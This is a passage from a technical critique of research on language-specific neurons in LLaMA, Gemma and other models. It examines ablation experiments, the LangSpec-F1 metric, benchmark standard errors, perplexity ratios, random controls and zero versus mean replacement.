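How the neurons are distributed across layers probably matters as well. Of the 836 Vietnamese neurons in Tang and colleagues' list, 274 are in the first of 32 layers, compared with the 26 expected from an even distribution. A random set has more of its neurons in the middle layers, where random deactivation did the most damage in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The neurons LAPE selects in the last layers may also matter little here because the model only has to choose an answer, as in XNLI.

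Le and Li count any column of the feed-forward matrices as a neuron, which is a third possible explanation. A column of $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to one neuron in the usual sense, but a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ produces one coordinate of the block's output, so zeroing it removes what all 11,008 neurons in the layer add to that coordinate. If the random sets include such columns and LAPE's sets don't, the random ablations are much harsher for the same number of "neurons".

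### What LangSpec-F1 rewards

Le and Li summarise each ablation with LangSpec-F1. Let $S$ be the intact model's score in the target language, $d$ the loss in that language, and $m$ the largest loss in any other language, with gains counted as zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{d}{d+m}, \qquad R = \frac{d}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

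$P$ is high when the target language loses more than the others, and $R$ is high when it loses a large part of its original score. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler one:

$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2d}{S + d + m}$$

For CRANE's English set, this is 21.92 / (45.79 + 10.96 + 9.11), or 0.333, which matches the published value. The same calculation gives the other published values to within 0.0003.

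LangSpec-F1 mostly measures on-target damage, a weakness that the simpler formula makes obvious. $S$ is much larger than the losses, so collateral damage hardly affects the score. Ablating CRANE's English set lowered English performance by 11.0 points and Vietnamese by 9.1. The set would have scored 0.386 with no collateral damage and 0.324 if Vietnamese had dropped as much as English.

Even so, CRANE's Chinese set does badly. Ablating it lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points and the Vietnamese score by 3.8. That gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.078, about half the 0.153 of the random set with the same budget. Le and Li nevertheless write that CRANE beats both baselines "across all language and benchmark settings". Random neurons are not selected for any language, so the other two random sets can also be scored with Chinese as the target. They get 0.142 and 0.106, which are also higher than CRANE's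 score.

### How large a loss has to be

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its developers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

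Belebele has 900 questions per language, so the intact model's score of 37.2% has a standard error of 1.6 points. C-Eval's developers publish answers for only 1,346 validation questions, and every C-Eval score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,346.

A loss is the difference between two scores, and part of their error cancels because both versions of the model answer the same questions. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. By this rule, a loss needs to be about twice the standard error of one score to be distinguishable from noise.

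| | MMLU | C-Eval | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 14,000 | 1,346 | 900 |
| Standard error, in points | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Smallest loss that stands out at the 5% level | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

By this standard, none of LAPE's nine changes is distinguishable from zero, including the apparent gain in Vietnamese. Ablating CRANE's Chinese set measurably lowers the English and Vietnamese scores but not the Chinese ones. The random "Chinese" set does 1.5 points more damage on C-Eval, but this difference is also within the error, so random neurons may not matter more to Chinese than CRANE's do, though there is no sign that they matter less.

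The rule of thumb comes from pairs of different models, and an ablated model may agree with its intact version much more often. If exactly one of the two versions is right on a share $q$ of the questions, and their scores differ by $d$ (as a proportion), Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

Ablating CRANE's Chinese neurons reduced the number of correct answers on C-Eval by a net 21, or 1.6 points. If 5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the loss would probably be real. If a quarter switched, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the loss could be chance. Le and Li would need to publish the result for each question to show which is the case.

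However, the standard error could be larger, because some Belebele questions share a passage. The 900 questions cover 488 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get both questions about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test and by 3 on another. Belebele has at most two questions per passage, so the factor can't be much above 1.4, which would make the standard error 2.2 points. The 3.8-point drop in Vietnamese from ablating CRANE's Chinese set would then no longer be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

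### The floor at 25%

Guessing among four options gets about 25% right, so the scores have little room to fall. The intact model scores 20.8 points above chance on MMLU, 12.2 on Belebele and 9.7 on C-Eval.

The floor isn't exactly 25% either, because a badly damaged model may pick the same letter every time and score the share of questions for which that letter is correct. *AC-EVAL* (2024), a paper on a benchmark of ancient Chinese, gives those shares for C-Eval, from 22.9% for A to 26.4% for C. Ablating CRANE's English or Vietnamese set leaves the C-Eval score at about 28%. That is close to the floor, so one ablation could damage Chinese considerably more than the other without a visible difference in scores.

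Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese set lowered the Belebele score to 22.3%, slightly below chance. Guessing would produce a score this low about 3% of the time, and a preference for one answer letter could also explain it. Either way, the score can't reveal any further damage to Vietnamese. If Le and Li had zeroed more neurons, MMLU could have lost another ten points while Belebele stayed the same, making the ablation look less specific to Vietnamese than it was.

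LangSpec-F1 doesn't account for the floor that guessing sets on each score. If an ablation destroyed the model so completely that it guessed on all three tests, the loss with English as the target would be 20.8 points and the largest collateral loss would be 12.2, giving a LangSpec-F1 of 0.53. That is higher than any result in the table, even though the ablation has no specificity. A perfect attack on Chinese, which reduced C-Eval to 25% and left the other two tests untouched, would get only 0.44.

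### Three languages, three different tests

Ablating CRANE's English set removed 53% of the English score above chance, compared with 69% for Chinese and 75% for Vietnamese. English therefore had the smallest relative loss, although its drop in the table is the largest in points (11.0, compared with 9.1 and 6.7 for the other two languages).

Neither calculation compares languages fairly, because the tests measure different abilities. MMLU and C-Eval test knowledge of many subjects, while Belebele tests comprehension of a given passage. An ablation that made the model worse at using a passage would lower only the Belebele score, which would look like damage to Vietnamese.

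Le and Li could have separated the two explanations by running Belebele in all three languages, since Bandarkar and colleagues had the same questions translated into 122 language variants. If ablating the Vietnamese set also lowered the score on the English version by 15 points, the neurons would have more to do with reading than with Vietnamese. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that translation can change the difficulty of the questions. The floor would also remain a problem, because the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 58.6% in English in their tests but averaged only 34.1% in the other languages.

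It is safer to compare the published scores down a column, between different ablations on the same test. On MMLU, CRANE's Vietnamese set did as much damage as its English set, within the error. On C-Eval, its Chinese set did the least damage of the three. Only Belebele has the expected order, with the Vietnamese set lowering the score by 5.8 points more than the English one. The sets may also differ in size between languages, which would account for part of any difference down a column.

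### The same neurons in the chat model

Le and Li then zeroed the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the version that Meta trained further to hold conversations. They repeated the three benchmarks and also had GPT-4o grade answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, following Tang and colleagues' protocol. The intact chat model averaged 7.99 in English, 6.83 in Chinese and 7.01 in Vietnamese. These are the losses:

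| Neurons set to zero | MMLU | C-Eval | Belebele | English grade | Chinese grade | Vietnamese grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.23 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.66 | 0.30 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| CRANE, English | 3.05 | 1.41 | 7.00 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 3.77 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.75 | 0.30 | 3.34 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
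| CRANE, Vietnamese | 2.93 | 2.16 | 12.00 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 2.07 |

Ablating LAPE's neurons again made almost no difference, even to written answers. By contrast, in Tang and colleagues' experiment on a 70-billion-parameter base model, zeroing a language's LAPE neurons lowered the grade for answers in that language by 1 to 1.8 points. The two experiments differ in model size, chat training, judge and probably the number of neurons ablated, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results. Still, the new result weakens the idea that ablating LAPE's neurons looked harmless only because multiple-choice tests don't require writing.

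Ablating CRANE's English neuron set hurt Vietnamese more than English on both kinds of test. The effect was especially uneven on the graded answers, where Vietnamese lost 3.77 points and English lost 2.04, but the set still has a LangSpec-F1 of 0.30. The two kinds of test also give conflicting results about which neurons Vietnamese depends on. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese Belebele scores by 12 points, and ablating the English set lowered them by 7. But on the graded Vietnamese answers, the English set did almost twice as much damage as the Vietnamese set.

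Le and Li conclude that some of the neurons CRANE found in the base model keep their influence after chat training. The losses support this conclusion, but they don't show that the influence is specific to a particular language. The chat experiments also include no random neurons for comparison. Random sets outscored CRANE's Chinese neurons in the base model, and even LAPE's Chinese neurons score higher than CRANE's in the chat model, with a LangSpec-F1 of 0.025 against 0.015.

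## When an ablation lowers perplexity

Some of Le and Li's ablations slightly raised benchmark scores, though never by more than chance could explain. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reported much larger apparent improvements in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. When they overwrote one set of Hindi neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, Hindi perplexity fell to 0.31 times its normal value. They attribute this to the model switching to English. But a model that switches to English should be worse at predicting a given Hindi text, and the paper doesn't make clear what text they scored.

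### Sorting neurons by script and word order

Verma and colleagues tested whether the neurons that LAPE selects respond to a language or to its script. They ran LAPE on FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, first in the original scripts and then with the non-Latin scripts converted to Latin letters. The overlap set contains the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected in both runs, and the only-native set contains those it selected only when the Hindi was in Devanagari, its usual script.

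The two runs selected mostly different neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 11% of the neurons on at least one of a language's two lists were on both. If the lists are equally long, they share about a fifth of their neurons. For example, two lists of 100 with 20 in common contain 180 different neurons, and 20 is about 11% of 180.

English also has an only-native set, although English text is already in Latin letters. This is probably because LAPE compares languages. When Hindi and Russian are written in their own scripts, a neuron that responds to any Latin letters looks specific to English and a few other languages. When all the text is in Latin letters, the same neuron is active for every language, so LAPE no longer selects it. The English only-native set therefore probably contains many neurons that respond to Latin script rather than to English.

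For the second comparison, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and ran LAPE again. This time the overlap was about 60%, so equally long lists would share about three-quarters of their neurons. The neurons that LAPE selected only for normal word order form the only-unshuffled set.

### Hindi neurons with English averages

On the script-based sets, Verma and colleagues used cross-language mean replacement. While the model processed Hindi, they fixed each Hindi neuron at its average activation on English text, and they likewise fixed English neurons at their Hindi averages. This is non-target mean replacement with one non-target language. It removes the information a Hindi neuron carries about each token, but also gives the neuron a value typical of English, which could push the model towards English.

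They set the word-order neurons to zero instead. In both experiments they changed all layers at once and tested the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the whole model, but did not state how many random sets they used.

The next table gives the average ratio of ablated to clean perplexity for the script-based sets. A ratio above 1 means the ablation made prediction worse. For the two Llama models, the ratio for random neurons is in brackets.

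| Neurons overwritten | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, overlap | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.90 |
| English, only-native | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.82 (1.00) | 5.21 |
| Hindi, overlap | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) | 2.23 |
| Hindi, only-native | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) | 0.68 |

Verma and colleagues describe the two Llama models as qualitatively similar because the only-native Hindi neurons have dramatic effects in both. But the same kind of intervention cut Hindi perplexity by two-thirds in the smaller model and multiplied it almost eightfold in the larger one. The English only-native result also changes sign, and a switch to English can't explain why English perplexity fell in the larger model.

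These are the ratios for zeroing the word-order sets, with random neurons in brackets for all three models:

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, overlap | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| English, only-unshuffled | 0.96 (1.04) | 0.83 (0.99) | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Hindi, overlap | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Hindi, only-unshuffled | 1.08 (0.95) | 0.86 (1.02) | 0.40 (2.56) |
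| French, overlap | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| French, only-unshuffled | 0.94 (0.96) | 0.87 (1.02) | 1.26 (1.40) |
| Chinese, overlap | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |
| Chinese, only-unshuffled | 0.94 (0.98) | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.08 (3.15) |

In the Llama models, zeroing the Hindi overlap neurons did far more damage than zeroing random ones. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons cut English perplexity to 0.31 times its normal value, the same ratio as in Llama's Hindi result. Since the text was already English and the neurons were random, a ratio that low can occur without a switch to English or any special connection between the neurons and a language.

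Across the two tables, 19 of the 36 ablations of selected neurons lowered perplexity. If Verma and colleagues had reported only the size or significance of each change, readers could have mistaken these decreases for damage.

### Can a switch to English explain the fall?

If an ablation moves probability from Hindi tokens to English ones, the correct next token in a fixed Hindi text usually becomes less likely, and perplexity rises. For the perplexity ratio to fall to 0.31, the correct tokens must become about 3.2 times as likely on average. A switch to English might make a few names and numbers in Latin characters more likely, but hardly enough to lower perplexity that much across whole Hindi sentences.

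Experiments that amplify language neurons support the same conclusion. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, amplifying a language's own neurons sometimes lowered perplexity on FLORES text, while amplifying another language's neurons generally raised it, except between some closely related languages.

The explanation would work if Verma and colleagues scored text the model generated. A small model may well assign lower perplexity to its own fluent English than to its own Hindi. But the clean and ablated perplexities would then come from different texts, and their ratio would not measure damage to Hindi.

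Verma and colleagues don't make clear which text they used to measure perplexity. They describe computing clean and ablated perplexities "for each example" from FLORES+, which suggests they scored fixed sentences, but they attribute the result to what happened in "generations". They don't give the perplexity formula or specify which tokens they scored.

The size of the perplexities doesn't fit either reading well. Hindi perplexity fell by 1,800 on average, and dividing this by the proportional fall of 0.688 gives a clean perplexity of roughly 2,600. The same calculation gives about 2,400 for English. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 other models on another part of the same collection, and none had an English perplexity above 53. The Hindi value after the ablation, about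 800, is also far too high for fluent English that the model had just written. Unusual scoring, such as counting the padding tokens that bring sentences to equal length, might explain these numbers, but nothing in the paper that reports them confirms this.

Perplexity on a fixed text can also fall because the model becomes less confident. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.0001 the other half, so its perplexity is 141. If an ablation flattens the predictions so that every correct token gets 0.01, perplexity falls to 100, although the model no longer predicts any token well. This could have happened in the Hindi experiment, but Verma and colleagues report no measure of accuracy or confidence that would show whether it did.

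### The published continuations

Verma and colleagues print example outputs from the ablated models, but all of them come from zeroing the word-order overlap neurons, not from the condition with the ratio of 0.31. With those neurons zeroed, Llama-3.2-1B produced English sentences for some Hindi prompts and words that mixed scripts for others, such as "criminal" with a Devanagari first letter.

These examples count against the proposed explanation. In the same model and language, zeroing the overlap neurons also made some continuations switch to English, yet perplexity rose to 2.79 times its normal value. So switching to English doesn't reliably lower perplexity as Verma and colleagues measured it. But the printed examples are a selection, and the other intervention might have affected perplexity differently if it caused a more complete switch.

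They say Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose to 7.74 because the model switched into other languages such as Bengali, but they don't report how often either model produced each language. If perplexity were measured on fixed Hindi text, the increase would not need this explanation, because removing neurons the model needs for Hindi should make it predict Hindi worse.

### Identifying the output language

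A language classifier could show how often each ablation makes the model stop writing in Hindi. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) used one, GlotLID, after intervening on Llama-3.1-8B to make it write Hindi in a different script. Switching from Latin letters to Devanagari worked with weaker interventions than switching the other way, a difference that averaging the two directions would have hidden.

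For languages whose romanised forms GlotLID doesn't cover, they checked which Unicode ranges the characters belonged to. This can separate Devanagari from Bengali or Latin characters, and could also be used to count words that mix scripts, but it can't distinguish English from romanised Hindi, or Hindi from Marathi, which also uses Devanagari.

A classifier's label doesn't show whether the text makes sense. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), deactivating one group of 1,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced gibberish. Deactivating a second group also produced gibberish in many cases, but sometimes gave a coherent answer in another language. A useful count would therefore include a category for incoherent output, and a person or a second model would check a sample.

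Researchers can also detect a shift between languages without generating text. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compares the probabilities of the same answer in two languages. Its Language Steering Shift score is the share of examples in which the intervention increases $\delta$, the log-probability of the target-language answer minus that of the source-language answer. The score ignores the size of the increase, so a negligible shift counts as much as a complete change of language. With Indonesian prompts, even zeroing the English neurons made the English answer relatively more likely in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

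FLORES+ would allow a more informative version of this test because every Hindi sentence has an English translation. Verma and colleagues could score the correct Hindi continuation and the English one after each Hindi prefix, with and without the ablation. An ablation that switches the model to English should make the English continuation more likely and the Hindi one less likely. If the Hindi continuation also became more likely, the fall in perplexity would need another explanation.

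### Different replacements for different sets

Verma and colleagues conclude in the main text from the two experiments that neurons stable under changes of script or word order matter most for generation. The word-order results partly support this, especially for Hindi in the Llama models, but the script results don't, because overwriting the script-stable neurons had little effect in either Llama model. The appendix accordingly describes neurons that aren't tied to script as unimportant for generation.

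The sets also received different replacement values, so 0.31 for one Hindi set and 2.79 for another can't show which neurons matter more. The two sets may consist largely of the same neurons. If both came from the same Hindi list, and the only-native set contains about 80% of it and the word-order overlap set about 75%, they share at least 55% of the list. These percentages are rough because they are based on averages over languages. Still, the opposite signs could come from using English averages for one set and zeros for the other.

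*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows this effect directly. Setting the English neurons selected by its method to a mean did much more damage than setting them to zero, while the choice of replacement made little difference for LAPE's English neurons. The paper therefore compares the two selection methods separately under each replacement. Verma and colleagues could do the same by applying both replacements to all their Hindi sets.

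Even with the same replacement, set size could account for part of the word-order overlap set's greater effect, because that set probably has about three times as many neurons as the only-unshuffled set. Comparing each set with a random set of the same size helps only if the random result is stable.

### What a paired t-test leaves out

For each sentence $i$, Verma and colleagues compared the perplexity ratio under the selected neurons with the ratio under random ones. If $d_i$ is the difference, $\bar{d}$ its average and $s_d$ its standard deviation over $n$ sentences, the paired t-test uses

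$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Pairing cancels out differences in difficulty between sentences, but the result still depends on which random neurons Verma and colleagues drew.

The choice of random set can change the result, as it does for the English only-unshuffled neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing these neurons gave a ratio of 0.963, compared with 1.044 for the random control (p = 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸), so they seemed less important than random neurons. The other random set for English, matched to the overlap neurons, gave 0.954, and against that set they would have seemed slightly more important. The two random sets may differ in size, but their ratios differ by 0.090, which is more than the 0.081 difference between the selected neurons and their control.

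To generalise beyond one random set, the standard error needs a second term. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between random sets, the standard error with one set is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \tau^2}$$

The p-value above implies that the first part, $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, is only about 0.003, so testing more sentences would hardly help. Averaging over $m$ independent random sets would reduce the second term to $\tau^2/m$. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using five different seeds to sample its random control neurons.

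The variation is much larger in Gemma, where the two random sets for Chinese multiplied perplexity by 0.15 and 3.15. A p-value from a comparison with either set is weak evidence of whether the selected neurons are unusual. In the Llama models, all four random sets that Verma and colleagues zeroed on Hindi text gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06, so the increases to 2.79 and 4.35 from zeroing the selected neurons are unlikely to be due to an odd random set. The increases could still reflect the selected neurons' layers or how often those neurons are active, because the random sets matched them only in number.

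The 100 sentences aren't fully independent either, because neighbouring FLORES+ sentences often come from the same article. For example, the first two printed sentences both describe a diagnostic chip from Stanford. As with Belebele's shared passages, this dependence makes the true standard error larger than the calculated one.

The way results are averaged can also change the sign of an effect. For Gemma's Hindi overlap neurons, the average perplexity ratio was 1.11, but average perplexity fell by 34. This can happen when perplexity rises on easy sentences and falls on hard ones. For example, if one sentence goes from 20 to 40 and another from 400 to 200, the average ratio is 1.25, but average perplexity falls by 90. The average NLL change is zero, because doubling one perplexity and halving the other cancel out on a logarithmic scale.

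## A control matched for how far each neuron is moved

Verma and colleagues matched their random neurons to the selected ones only in number. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also matches them by layer and by how far the ablation moves each neuron from its usual activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one language's neurons raised the NLL by an average of 1.198 per token in that language and 0.006 in the others. Moving random neurons equally far raised it by 0.013 in both cases. The result for the target language is strong, but the result for the other languages is weaker than it looks. When the model processes those languages, the ablation barely moves the selected neurons, while the control moves the random ones far in every language.

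### Selecting neurons by the overlap of their activations

LAPE counts how often a neuron's gate activation is positive. The researchers instead compared the full distribution of its values in the seven languages that Tang and colleagues had used. They built a histogram for each neuron and language from 100,000 Wikipedia tokens, and measured how much each pair of distributions overlaps:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

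Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ on language $k$. The overlap is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. Suppose a neuron's distributions overlap by 0.80 for French and Spanish, 0.15 for French and Japanese, and 0.20 for Spanish and Japanese. If Japanese is separated from the other two, the largest overlap between the groups is 0.20, while either other split gives 0.80. The smaller group, here Japanese alone, becomes the neuron's language set. The method keeps the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is no higher than a threshold, set at 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

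This selected 3,626 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. Of these, 2,972 are single-language and 654 are multi-language, with two or three languages each. Several other ways of comparing the distributions selected nearly the same neurons.

The rule finds neurons that LAPE can't. Some are positive on every language but take much higher values on one, while others take unusually low values on one language. About 70% of the English single-language neurons have a negative average on English text.

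### Selectivity and the matched control

The researchers ablated each neuron by fixing its gate activation at its average over the non-target languages, so that the replacement would be within the neuron's typical range. They cited *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning.

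They summarised the results as selectivity, the sum of the on-target NLL changes divided by the sum of each set's average off-target change. For a multi-language set, the on-target change is the average across the languages in the set, and the off-target change is the average across the rest.

For the control, the researchers drew random neurons that neither their method nor LAPE had selected, with the same number in each layer. They measured how far, in standard deviations, each ablation moved the selected neurons from their target-language average, then moved the random neurons by the same amount in the same direction. They measured the results for the random neurons on Wikipedia text they had not used for selection and averaged them over three draws.

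| Target language | Neurons replaced | Distance moved, in standard deviations | On-target NLL change | On-target NLL change, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 1.61 | 1.466 | 0.010 |
| Chinese | 27 | 1.85 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| French | 780 | 2.12 | 1.208 | 0.021 |
| Spanish | 616 | 2.05 | 1.843 | 0.014 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 1.91 | 1.662 | 0.007 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 2.04 | 0.605 | 0.028 |
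| Japanese | 247 | 2.17 | 1.596 | 0.010 |
| Average | | | 1.198 | 0.013 |

An NLL increase of 1.198 multiplies perplexity by 3.3, and an increase of 0.013 multiplies it by 1.013. Only the Chinese set did little damage, because the method assigns most Chinese neurons to sets shared with other languages.

Three random draws would normally be too few, since the ranking method can't give a probability below 25% with three. This hardly matters for on-target damage because the gap is so large. Indonesian has the highest random average, 0.028. Unless one of its draws improved Indonesian, the worst can't have exceeded 0.084, compared with 0.605 for the selected neurons.

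A rare random set could still do far more damage. Wilam found that the spread of damage from random sets in a code model kept growing with more draws, because a few sets happened to include neurons the model relied on heavily. At the end of that model's pretraining, only 8 of 16 selected sets did more damage than every one of 320 random sets.

The researchers also moved the random neurons half as far, which lowered the average damage from 0.013 to 0.006. The damage roughly halved with the distance, as a dose–response effect would predict, although the researchers took the result as evidence against one. The better argument is that the effect is far too small to explain the damage from the selected neurons. If damage rose in proportion to distance, the random neurons would have to move about 90 times as far to cause as much damage as the selected ones.

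The control gave similar results in Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, where the on-target averages were 1.395 for selected neurons and 0.010 for random ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers compared selection methods but reported no displacement-matched control. The English neurons they selected raised that model's English NLL by 1.49, compared with 0.23 for LAPE's, and off-target damage stayed near zero.

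### Equal distances for neurons, unequal distances for the model

The researchers conclude that the damage depends on which neurons they replaced, not how far they moved them. This holds when distance is measured in each neuron's own standard deviations. But later layers receive the residual stream, and replacing the selected neurons may have moved the stream much further than replacing the random ones did.

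One reason is that a standard deviation is a bigger step for some neurons than for others. The French neurons average 1.13 on French and −0.03 on the other languages, so moving them by 2.12 standard deviations changes their raw activation by about 1.16. The same shift would move a random neuron with a standard deviation of 0.2 by only 0.42.

The neurons' effects may also add up differently. If $N$ neurons each push the residual stream by a length $\ell$, the combined push has a length of about $\ell\sqrt{N}$ if their directions are unrelated, and $\ell N$ if they all push in the same direction. For the 247 Japanese neurons, that is about $16\ell$ and $247\ell$. Neurons that respond to the same language may well push in similar directions, though the study does not report the combined displacement.

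Kousar and Zia (2026) matched the combined displacement in image-recognition models in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded the change to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the coordinates of that change, which kept its length but removed its relation to what the block had computed. They averaged over ten shuffles.

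In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing block, the real ablations and the shuffled changes lowered accuracy almost equally, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did.

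A similar control for language neurons would show whether ablation damages the model's Japanese because of what the neurons contribute or because replacing them changes the residual stream so much. Even if the size of that change explained much of the damage, the method would still have found neurons whose combined output is unusually large on one language.

### Zero compared with the non-target mean

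An appendix to the study repeats the ablations with zero, for both its own single-language neurons and those that LAPE selects in the same model. These are the on-target NLL changes:

| Target language | Overlap method, zero | Overlap method, non-target mean | LAPE, zero | LAPE, non-target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.011 | 1.466 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Chinese | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.280 | 0.332 |
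| French | 0.297 | 1.208 | 0.121 | 0.141 |
| Spanish | 0.165 | 1.843 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| Vietnamese | 0.881 | 1.662 | 0.406 | 0.918 |
| Indonesian | 0.419 | 0.605 | 0.239 | 0.336 |
| Japanese | 0.834 | 1.596 | 1.724 | 2.169 |
| Average | 0.373 | 1.198 | 0.406 | 0.568 |

English has the largest proportional difference. Setting the English neurons to their average on other languages does more than 100 times as much damage as setting them to zero. On English text, their activations average close to zero, typically within half a standard deviation, so setting them to zero changes little. Their average on other languages is 0.69, which is 1.61 standard deviations from their English level. An experimenter who used only zero would conclude that these neurons hardly matter to English.

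The researchers also tested whether the English neurons affect which language the model writes. They tried to switch the model from English to another language by setting English neurons to their non-English average and the other language's neurons to their own average. The model wrote in the intended language in 75% of outputs when they used only the English neurons with negative English averages, 15% when they used only those with positive averages, and 1% when they used LAPE's neurons.

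The paper describes replacement with zero and replacement with the mean as giving relatively similar results outside English, but the French damage is four times as large with the mean as with zero, and the Spanish damage is eleven times as large. The Spanish result is surprising because the Spanish neurons' mean on other languages is −0.01, almost the same as zero.

Much of the damage attributed to the 616 Spanish neurons might come from about a dozen of them. These neurons, about 2% of the total, have a negative average activation on Spanish. If they are usually positive on other languages, replacing them with the non-Spanish mean turns on signals that are normally off in Spanish, while setting them to zero leaves them near their usual level. Replacing only those neurons would test this.

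For LAPE's sets, replacing activations with the mean mostly did similar damage to replacing them with zero. The mean did more than twice as much damage as zero for Vietnamese, but at most about 40% more for the other languages. The results may be similar because LAPE's activity threshold excludes neurons that are rarely positive on the target language.

The choice of replacement also changes which method seems to find the more important neurons. When activations were replaced with zero, LAPE's sets did slightly more on-target damage on average, but they were also larger, with 4,587 neurons compared with 2,972 for the overlap method. With the non-target mean, the overlap method's sets did about twice as much damage as LAPE's. In Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from Alibaba, the overlap method leads modestly with either replacement, averaging 1.43 compared with LAPE's 1.38 for zero, and 1.85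 compared with 1.61 for the mean.

### Why low off-target damage is partly built in

The argument here is based on the design of the experiment, not on a reported result. The Japanese neuron in the earlier example averages 0.2 on English, 0.4 on French and 1.8 on Japanese, so its non-target mean is 0.3. If its standard deviation is 0.75, the ablation moves it by two standard deviations on Japanese but hardly at all on the other two languages. The control moves a typical random neuron, whose average is about the same in every language, by two standard deviations in all of them.

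| Average displacement, in standard deviations | English text | French text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese neuron set to 0.3 | +0.13 | −0.13 | −2.00 |
| Matched random neuron | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The off-target figures of 0.006 and 0.013 are therefore not directly comparable. Subtracting the second from the first gives an excess damage of −0.007, which would suggest that the model's Japanese neurons matter less for French than ordinary neurons do, but their smaller displacement could explain the difference. The researchers also cite the random neurons' equal damage to target and other languages as evidence that the control has no language selectivity, but a control that moves neurons equally in every language could hardly have shown any.

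In the linear case, the non-target mean is the gentlest possible constant for the other languages. If a neuron has variance $s_j^2$ and average $\mu_j$ on language $j$, and all the other languages are equally sensitive to it, the total off-target loss from replacing it with $r$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq k}\big[s_j^2 + (\mu_j - r)^2\big]$$

This is smallest when $r$ is the average of the $\mu_j$, which is the value the researchers inserted. The intervention therefore minimises the harm that Li and Janson call spoofing in the languages where the experimenter hopes to see little damage.

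This choice accounts for only part of the low off-target damage. The remaining term, $s_j^2$, measures how much the neuron varies within each other language, and would be large if the model used the neuron heavily for those languages. Most of the non-English sets also average close to zero on other languages, so even zero ablation would not move the typical neuron far there. But the English neurons average 0.69 on the other languages, so setting them to zero could do much more collateral damage than setting them to the non-target mean.

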